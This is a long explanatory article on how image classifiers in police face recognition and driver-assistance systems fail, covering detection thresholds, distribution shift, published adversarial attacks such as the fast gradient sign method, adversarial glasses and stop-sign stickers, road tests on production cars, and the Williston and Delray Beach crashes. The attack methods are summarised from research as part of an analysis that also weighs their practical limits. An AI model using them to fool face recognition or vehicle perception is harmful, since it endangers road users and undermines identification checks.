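# Brittle machine-learning classifiers in policing and driving: how they fail, what the failures have cost, and what they imply for AI alignment

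## How a perception model decides and what makes it brittle

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of categories. Carmakers use classifiers to find vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and police forces use similar programs to search photo databases for a suspect's face. The best of these models make very few mistakes on their developers' test data. They can also be brittle, meaning that their accuracy drops sharply when an input differs, by accident or by design, from the data used to train and test them. Errors by such systems have played a part in wrongful arrests and in road deaths, including one in Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing its path. Researchers disagree about whether the errors hold any lessons for alignment, the problem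 of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

### From pixels to the brakes

A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A detector, a model that finds and classifies objects in an image, passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those into something like a wheel or a leg. The detector learns these patterns, called features, rather than having them written by hand. During training, software adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's outputs agree with the labels on the training images. What the detector learns depends on its training distribution, which is the kinds of scene the images came from and how common each kind was. If the developer collected mostly dry streets in daylight, the model has had few examples of a pedestrian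 in sleet.

The last layer outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for every category the model can detect. A score of 0.8 for "pedestrian" can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 contain pedestrians. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold and passes the rest to the programs that track objects and decide whether to brake. In most systems the threshold is fixed, according to *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026).

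The system can report something that is not there, which is a false positive, or fail to report a real object, which is a missed detection. The invented scores below, for eight things in one street scene, show how raising the threshold can reduce false positives but increase missed detections.

| What the camera recorded | Pedestrian? | Score | Threshold at 0.7 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
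| Woman on a crossing | Yes | 0.97 | Detected | Detected |
| Man beside a parked van | Yes | 0.81 | Detected | Detected |
| Life-size figure on a poster | No | 0.74 | False positive | False positive |
| Child half hidden by a car | Yes | 0.62 | Missed | Detected |
| Shadow across the lane | No | 0.55 | Correctly ignored | False positive |
| Man in a dark coat at dusk | Yes | 0.38 | Missed | Detected |
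| Rubbish bag on the kerb | No | 0.31 | Correctly ignored | False positive |
| Lamp post | No | 0.12 | Correctly ignored | Correctly ignored |

With the threshold at 0.7, the car misses two people and reacts to one poster. At 0.3, it finds all four people but also reacts to three things that are not people. At 0.9, it no longer reacts to the poster, but it detects only the woman on the crossing. No threshold gets all eight right, because the poster scored higher than the child. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the car makes, whereas a better model would separate the scores of people from those of everything else.

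Engineers measure this trade-off with precision, the share of reported detections that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces precision from two of three to four of seven and raises recall from two of four to four of four. *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a model that outputs driving actions such as "Stop/slow down" directly. Real detectors can also miss real objects and report non-existent ones at the same threshold. In the tests in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a widely used detector called YOLOv5 missed pedestrians at a threshold of 80% that it found at 50%. The same comparison included a false detection of a pedestrian with 89% confidence, which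 would have passed either threshold.

A low threshold helps a car miss fewer pedestrians, but the extra false alarms can also be dangerous. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a car that braked on single frames, with one false pedestrian per million of them, would brake for nothing about once every nine hours. On a motorway, the vehicle behind could hit it, and a driver who has been through this a few times may switch the feature off. Tracking software can wait until an object persists for several frames, which reduces false alarms but also delays the response to real people. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* proposes lowering the threshold when the image is poor, so that the system accepts more false alarms only when a miss is more likely. This works only if the system can detect that the image is poor.

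### From a face to a name

Face recognition begins in much the same way but ends in a comparison. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the steps. Software finds and aligns the face, and a neural network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what distinguishes that face from others. A second photograph goes through the same network. The software then computes a similarity score between the two lists, usually the cosine of the angle between them when they are treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions:

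similarity(*f*, *g*) = (*f* · *g*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*g*‖)

Two arrows pointing the same way score 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. Grother stresses that the system's owner sets that threshold to carry out a policy.

One-to-one verification compares a face with a single claimed identity, as a passport gate does. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, describes the usual way to measure accuracy, which is to fix the rate of false matches and count how many genuine pairs the system rejects. The best systems reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs while accepting 0.01% of pairs that show two different people.

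One-to-many search compares a face with everybody in a database, so even a low false match rate can produce many false matches. At a rate of 0.01%, a search of 19 million photographs would return about 1,900 strangers above the threshold, if every comparison carried the same risk. Search systems must therefore run at far stricter settings. Computer Weekly reported tests of the live face recognition used by two British police forces, in which the system falsely matched one person in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. That is roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons.

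A search can also run without a threshold. In what Grother calls "investigation", the system returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, ranked by score, however low the scores are, and a person looks through it. The software returns this list even if the person in the picture is not in the database, in which case every face on it is a false match. The human reviewer is the only check before someone on the list is named as a suspect.

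British police work with a mixture of the two. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of official tests puts the volume at around 25,000 searches a month, against some 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. A trained operator inspects the results, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both must treat it as intelligence and not as evidence. The tests themselves, in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), supply a measured counterpart to the invented table above. At a threshold of 0.90 the police software found the right person in 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, and never returned a stranger in searches where the person was absent. At 0.80 the figures were 99.0% and 2.7%. At 0.70 the software found 99.8% and returned a stranger in 32.6% of the searches that should have come back empty. (Scores from different products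 do not share a scale, so 0.6 in one company's software may be stricter than 0.8 in another's.)

For an investigator, an empty result is worse than a false match. *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021) reasons that, in work on threats, a few extra flags are worth it if they prevent the one true match from being missed. Wilding and Boffey describe police forces acting on that preference in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold because the software was producing more false matches for women, Black people and the young. The share of searches that yielded a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The network's weights stayed the same throughout. The council and the Home Office would not say which threshold is now in force,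 but the Home Office does say that at the police setting the software finds a true match more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's figures, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Jones (2026), in *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches.

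### Four sources of failure

Some wrong scores are caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. Grother divides such attacks on face recognition by their aim. Spoofing raises the similarity score so that the attacker passes as another person, and evasion lowers it so that the attacker avoids a match with their own earlier photograph. A morph, a single image blended from two faces, lets two people share a passport. Software that detects morphs is also brittle, because it can learn the traces left by one morphing program and then fail on images from a program it was not trained on.

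Other inputs are natural but unfamiliar. The gap between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments on it. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of street images, set its thresholds on similar images and tested it on a different collection, where most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues tested on foggy scenes and found that they could adjust the confidence scores afterward to better reflect the detector's accuracy, but the detector still located objects less well. Both teams had chosen their thresholds on familiar data, which guarantees nothing about how many objects a detector will miss in fog.

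Degraded sensing is a different problem because the image itself has lost information. Low sun can wash out part of the image, and a car that no longer appears there gets no score, so no detection threshold can catch it. A system that detected the loss could slow down or alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road safety regulator, describes nine crashes, one fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

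The last source of brittleness is using a system for a task it wasn't designed for. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, blur and resolution within which face recognition works. A poor enough image can produce a false match, as well as the low scores and misses one would expect. His slides include a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a different person. The equivalent in driving is using a feature designed for motorways on a road where lorries cross.

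These categories overlap, and a foggy street could belong to two of them. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies, supplied by different people. Wider training data may fix unfamiliarity but does little for a blinded camera, which needs other sensors or a reliable self-check. Misuse requires a rule that somebody enforces.

### Why a good average can mislead

Training reduces the average error over all examples. As *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) explains, a network can do well by that measure while failing systematically on a rare group. If one test image in a thousand shows an overturned lorry and the detector misses every one, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "hidden stratification" and gives the example of a medical model that scores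 well overall but keeps missing a rare, aggressive cancer. The National Physical Laboratory's figure of 2.7% for false positives at a threshold of 0.80 is also an average. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.0% for white men.

A breakdown by group helps only with cases that are in the test set, and the sources of failure above are often missing from it. A random sample of photographs contains few attacks, and it comes from the places the developers thought to look. Testers also leave out poor images. In the British evaluation, photographers replaced smartphone pictures that were blurred or showed the subject with closed eyes. The resulting images were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That score is sound, but it measures performance on an easier task than police searches, which use pictures from security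 cameras, doorbells and dashcams. The laboratory warns that image quality in real cases will vary and that the threshold may need adjusting.

Average scores can also make a system look less safe than it is. Recall counts every missed object equally, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a distant object that hardly any algorithm detected but that had no bearing on safety. Standard scores do not measure how often a system misses something it is about to hit, which is the useful figure for a road user.

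### Who is supposed to be watching

The consequences of a missed detection on the road depend on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies the usual vocabulary, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The grades apply to features rather than whole cars, since a driver may have a feature switched off.

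Driver assistance here means Level 2 automation, in which the feature steers and controls speed together. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over at any time. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. A driverless system is Level 4, which means it needs nobody to supervise from the driver's seat within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which its makers designed it. Driver assistance also has an operational design domain, and the driver has to know its limits where the software does not enforce them.

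Level 2 therefore depends on the driver's attention, which fades when the machine is usually right. Researchers call this automation complacency, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which describes drivers who grow less vigilant because the car handles routine traffic smoothly. Improving the model can make this worse, because a driver whose car errs twice a year, rather than every ten minutes, has little reason to keep watching and little practice at stepping in. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about the nine crashes, NHTSA writes that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that it was their job to intervene.

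Police reviewers may have the same weakness when a plausible face is at the top of the list. The Home Office relies on them to catch the software's errors, but the National Physical Laboratory excluded their performance from its tests, so its results don't show how many they catch.

When such a system does harm, the cause may be a wrong score from the model, or people's choices of its threshold, its sensors, its permitted uses and the human checks on it. Whether a better model would have prevented the harm depends on the cause in each case.

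## 2013–2018: Researchers fool image classifiers on purpose

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Deep networks, which have many layers, soon became the standard way to classify images. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a history of the field, credits them with "unprecedented accuracy". But in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that these networks were less stable than their accuracy suggested. A network that recognised a bus in one photograph could fail to recognise it in a copy whose pixels were very slightly lighter or darker, even though the change was too small to turn the bus into something else.

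They treated fooling the network as a search problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier *f* output that label:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

Here *x* and *r* are lists of numbers, one for each input, and ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Every pixel also had to stay within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate method, which worked on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. AlexNet labelled a batch of altered photographs "ostrich", whatever they showed. Across 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

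Random changes do far less damage than deliberate ones. The same researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Some small change will fool the classifier on almost every image, but such changes are so rare among all possible changes that random noise almost never produces one. For the same reason, ordinary test sets had not revealed the problem.

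The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker without access to the target model can therefore train a substitute and make images that fool it, which may also fool the target. In experiments on digits, images made to fool one simple model produced an error rate of 87.1% in another that differed only in one training setting, but images made for a simple model fooled a deeper one only 2% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change a network's answer for most natural photographs it is laid over, and that the same pattern works well on other networks.

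### The gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The search that Szegedy's group used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

In this formula, *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct label and θ the network's weights. *J* is the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. Each number in the image therefore changes by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Training uses the same kind of gradient to lower the loss, but changes the weights instead of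 the image.

The method changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified an ImageNet photograph when ε was just 0.007, roughly one brightness step. With ε at 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but the digits are almost black and white, and people can still read them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of about 63–69% across ImageNet for images altered by this method.

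Many researchers had blamed the problem on the complexity of deep networks, whose outputs can in principle change sharply between similar images. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the networks were too simple. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker can move every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that each change adds a little to the score. With *n* inputs and an average absolute weight of *m*, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*.

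A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the average absolute weight is 0.01 and that each input changes by a single brightness step, 1/255:

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

Each input contributes only about 0.00004, but together they shift the score by 5.9. If the model converts its score into a probability with a logistic function, as is usual, that shift takes it from 95% sure of the right answer to 5%. Random noise is so harmless because most of its contributions cancel. If the 150,528 changes had random signs, and the weights were all the same size, the typical shift would be about 0.015. Smaller images also allow smaller shifts, and the same weights on a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels would allow a shift of only 0.12.

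Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves enough like one because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this explanation "currently generally accepted" before offering another. Later measurements counted against it. If it were right, a network's response would follow a straight line from the original image to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the response bends along the way, and bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and the method works, but this doesn't establish why trained networks are so sensitive to these particular patterns. Researchers returned to that question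 after 2018.

The 2014 paper also tested a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images as well as clean ones. The network's error rate on digits altered with the gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it was still highly confident in its wrong answers. This was a large improvement, but only against the attack used in training. Defences proposed in the following years often did badly against attacks that their designers had not tried, and by 2018 other researchers had shown that 18 of them were weaker than first reported. Strong Go programs have a similar weakness, and researchers later found ways to beat them by steering them into positions that they evaluated wrongly.

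### Glasses, stop signs and a turtle

All of these attacks assume that someone can edit the image file after the photo is taken. Someone trying to get past a face recognition camera or confuse a passing car normally can't do that, and has to change what is in front of the camera instead. The first evidence that this might work came in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a classifier still misclassified many of them.

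In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) moved from flat prints to something a person could wear. They computed and printed a colour pattern for glasses frames that let the wearer either avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. The main experiments gave the attacker full access to the recognition model (a white-box attack), though the researchers also showed that similar techniques could work without it (a black-box attack). They made sure that an off-the-shelf printer could produce the frames, as they later reported in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). In a second follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the group claimed stronger attacks with the same kind of glasses. The weakness of the 2016 demonstration was that the wearers stood close to the camera, and their pose and the lighting hardly varied.

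Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the constant movement of a car's camera is enough to defeat the attack. They altered photographs of stop signs to hide them from an early version of the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from half a metre and from a metre and a half, to imitate a real sign a few metres away. At the shorter distance the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with one of the stronger methods. At the longer distance the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had stopped working, because the fine detail in the pattern had blurred away. A car driving towards the sign would therefore misread it over a short stretch at most.

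The results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. At a metre and a half, the detector also missed nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. In a parallel test on a classifier, one attack became more effective with distance, probably because its pattern was coarser. It cut the detection rate from 67% to 47% close up and from 30% to 7% further away. Lu's group showed that a pattern made for one view tends to fail in others. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

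Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that stickers on a real stop sign could fool a classifier from many distances and angles. They optimised the black and white stickers over many photographs and simulated views at once, so that the attack would not depend on any single view, and made them look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. They had built the classifier themselves, and it told 17 American road signs apart with 91% accuracy. From 15 fixed positions, up to 40 feet away and as much as 60 degrees to the side, it labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, too many for a majority vote over several frames to have corrected the error.

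The conditions of this experiment favored the attacker. The researchers had full access to the model, and they left open whether the attack would work without it. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they used a partly random crop instead, the success rate fell to about 70%. In a real car, the detector must find the sign in the whole scene, without manual cropping.

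Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, applied the same idea to three-dimensional objects. They computed a surface pattern for a model turtle while simulating changes in angle, distance and lighting as well as errors in the printer's colours, then 3D-printed the turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. The classifier had recognised an unaltered copy every time. The group also made a baseball that was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The attacker again had full access to the model. A pattern that must work from more viewpoints generally has to be stronger, which makes it more visible.

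Lu's group replied that these were still classifiers, and gave their result in the title of their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By the end of the year, Eykholt's group had reported a version of the stickers that fooled YOLO, and three of the four sceptics had fooled detectors too. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), describes physical objects that did so, along with digital examples that worked on both YOLO and a second standard detector but needed large changes to the image. There was now little doubt that such attacks could exist, but it was less clear that anyone outside a laboratory would want to use one.

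### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that someone would have reason to attack with an imperceptible change, but found no compelling example. Ian Goodfellow, first author of the gradient sign paper, was a co-author. The paper criticised dozens of others that presented defences as security measures but tested them only against attackers who make tiny changes to an image they did not choose. Real attackers rarely face such limits. A spammer can compose a picture from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

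They pointed out that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Wind already knocks signs over, so a car's designers have to cope with missing signs, and with the occasional pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it, whether or not anyone ever makes an adversarial sticker. A guard at a checkpoint would notice that someone in printed glasses looks nothing like the person they claim to be. A good prosthetic disguise fools both the guard and the software, so an attacker who could use either would prefer the disguise.

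The attackers that researchers did find in 2018 used cruder methods. People who illegally streamed pay-per-view boxing got past copyright filters by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, and their viewers didn't mind. Spammers put their text into images designed to defeat filters, and malware authors rewrote their code to avoid detection. Such attackers had been at work for years before 2013, and they didn't need their changes to be invisible.

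This is a strong argument against requiring attacks to be invisible, though subtlety may still help an attacker. The next driver will notice a fallen sign and somebody will put it back, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months and mislead only machines. Gilmer and colleagues partly accept this, noting that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. They objected to the stickers mainly because designing them takes expertise and they may not fool the model in an actual car.

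### Tests on production cars

Few people had checked whether such attacks worked on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but it and the other tests of this kind in those years each covered at most one car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported the first broad test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands, each with a feature that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors and relied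 on the attacks also working on the cars.

All four cars read the unaltered signs without a mistake. With the stickers on, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector never fooled the car, and the other two fooled it in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, which the researchers call C2. They withheld the makes and models and reported the results to the manufacturers. One of the two successes used the sticker attack by Eykholt's group, even though that attack had transferred between academic models less than 20% of the time.

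To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues examined what the cars did after detecting a sign. They held up a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. The software had stored the sign and its position, and deleted them only once the car had gone by. The group calls this spatial memorisation.

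It makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work for the whole approach. If the car reads the sign correctly for even a second, it will remember it. Making a car see a sign that isn't there becomes easier, since one brief success is enough. Suppose that the approach divides into *k* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each:

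- chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ᵏ
- chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at one half and five stretches, an attack that would have scored 50% in earlier papers hides a sign only 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. When the researchers applied a fuller version of this formula to the Eykholt group's attack, with full access to the model, its average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. The attack worked almost perfectly at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have read and stored the sign. The formula may exaggerate the drop, because multiplying the probabilities treats each stretch as independent, and an attack that works at 20 metres probably works at 19 as well.

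Memory cannot be the whole explanation for the failures on the road, as a breakdown by car makes clear.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Did the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Three of the four cars had this memory, including the only one that an attack defeated. The fourth resisted every attack without it. This suggests that many of the stickers never fooled the detectors in these cars, though four cars are too few to conclude much. Attacks had transferred unreliably between models since the first experiments on digits, and a manufacturer's model may differ from a public one in its training data, design and thresholds. The researchers present memorisation as one potential major factor and leave a full account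 of the causes to later work.

Some of the conditions also favoured the cars. The group tested them on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles an hour for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour, so it had roughly six times as many chances to read the sign. The road tests covered only attacks that hide signs, although by the group's own reasoning false signs are the greater danger to a car with this kind of memory.

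*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a review that appeared two months after the conference, still describes adversarial examples as "a huge risk" for automated driving. The car-park results don't support that claim for stickers on signs in general. They do show that an outsider with no access to a car's software can sometimes defeat it completely, and that nobody could have predicted from the published success rates which car would fail. The other cars' resistance may have been partly accidental. Some cars store a speed limit until they reach the sign because the limit only applies from there, and their resistance to stickers is a side effect.

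Researchers have also continued to attack face recognition, mostly in tests further from real products. *Ghost Attack* (2026) places an image between a person's face and the camera, using an old theatrical illusion that makes a reflection seem to hang in the air. It reports high success rates against five open-source recognition models, and claims to defeat the software that looks for masks and blended photographs at the same time. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tested interference on face photographs shown on a laptop screen rather than on people, which makes the experiment easier to repeat but leaves out changes of expression and pose. Attacks that work in these conditions may still fail at a border gate, just as most of the stickers failed on the cars. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) comes closer to actual use. It tests phone-screen patterns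 that help a person avoid recognition, using commercial face recognition services and a real camera. It also notes that researchers rarely test commercial, closed-source camera systems.

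## 2016–2020: The first fatal crashes and what the cars detected

Nobody had tampered with the scene in the first fatal crashes involving automated steering and braking, as researchers had in the sticker experiments. Two Teslas drove under lorry trailers in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Lorries and pedestrians are common on roads, and both lorries and the woman were in view for several seconds, but none of the cars braked in time.

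### Williston, 7 May 2016

Joshua Brown, aged 40, was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, on a clear afternoon. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance feature, was steering and controlling the speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes, and the car hit the side of its trailer at 74 miles an hour. The bonnet went underneath, the trailer tore the car's roof off, and Brown died. The car kept going for another 277 metres.

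The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The road was straight, and the two drivers could see each other clearly from the crest of a gentle slope 345 metres away. At the car's speed of 74 mph, they had up to 10.4 seconds to react. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem.

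The data contain no sign that the car detected the lorry, as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The cruise control registered no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds before the crash. The collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency braking did not operate, although both were switched on. Brown did not brake or steer. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit.

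The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and in that time the car sensed his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. The investigators could not establish why he wasn't watching the road.

Tesla gave its first public account on 30 June, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (Berg, 2016, *White Trailer Proved Invisible to Tesla's Autonomous System*). In a longer version, Tesla also blamed the trailer's height, its position across the road and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact" (The Next Web, 2016). According to this account, the camera image had too little contrast and the crash was a freak event.

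The contrast explanation is plausible, because a sun behind the car would have lit the trailer's side and made a white panel look much like the sky around it. But nobody outside Tesla could check this, because the images investigators recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event, and investigators had to rely on Tesla's software to read the rest of the data.

The NTSB concluded more broadly that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". Tesla had built its collision avoidance to recognise slow, stopped and braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. When the road safety regulator, NHTSA, tested a Model S on a track, the car avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a Mercedes tested for comparison responded effectively to crossing vehicles. A white trailer and a bright sky may have made detection harder, but the track tests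 suggest that the system could fail to respond to a crossing vehicle even without those conditions. Crossing traffic is a common hazard, since crashes at intersections make up 36% of all crashes in the United States.

In its statement, Tesla also compared this one death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot use with an American average of one per 94 million miles. One death is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. The miles driven on Autopilot were also not a representative sample of all driving.

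### How late a detection would still have helped

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. Brown's car was travelling at 33.1 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road can be put at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is also the limit that Uber set for its test cars. The stopping distance is then 33.1² / 14, or about 78 metres, which the car covered in 2.4 seconds. Later braking would have reduced the speed of the impact but not prevented it.

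| Time from the trailer when braking starts | Distance left | Speed at the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 17 m | 66 mph |
| 1.0 seconds | 33 m | 56 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 50 m | 45 mph |
| 2.0 seconds | 66 m | 29 mph |
| 2.4 seconds | 79 m | Car stops just short |

The system could therefore have failed to detect the lorry for about eight of the 10.4 seconds and still stopped the car, provided that it then braked hard at once. Ordinary cruise control would have needed more notice, because Tesla limited its braking to half the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, the car would have needed 112 metres to stop, or 3.4 seconds' notice.

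These figures slightly overstate the time the car had to brake, because the lorry was not in its way for all of the 10.4 seconds. The witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the lorry began its turn. Nobody knows how long the lorry had been in Brown's lane, because its engine computer lost the record of its speed when somebody moved it the next day. For the second Florida crash, the investigators did have an estimate of the lorry's speed.

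### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

Almost three years later a Tesla Model 3 hit a lorry's trailer on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, also in Florida. The lorry had come out of a farm entrance at about 11 mph without stopping at the stop sign. The car was doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. It passed under the trailer, losing its roof, and the 50-year-old driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the scenario as similar to that of the Williston crash.

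This crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, before twilight, on a stretch of road with no street lamps, so a bright sky could not have hidden the trailer. The trailer carried the red and white reflective tape that federal rules require along the lower edge of its sides.

Autopilot had been on for 9.9 seconds, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no warning because, at that speed, it waited about 25 seconds before the first one, long enough to travel more than 770 metres.

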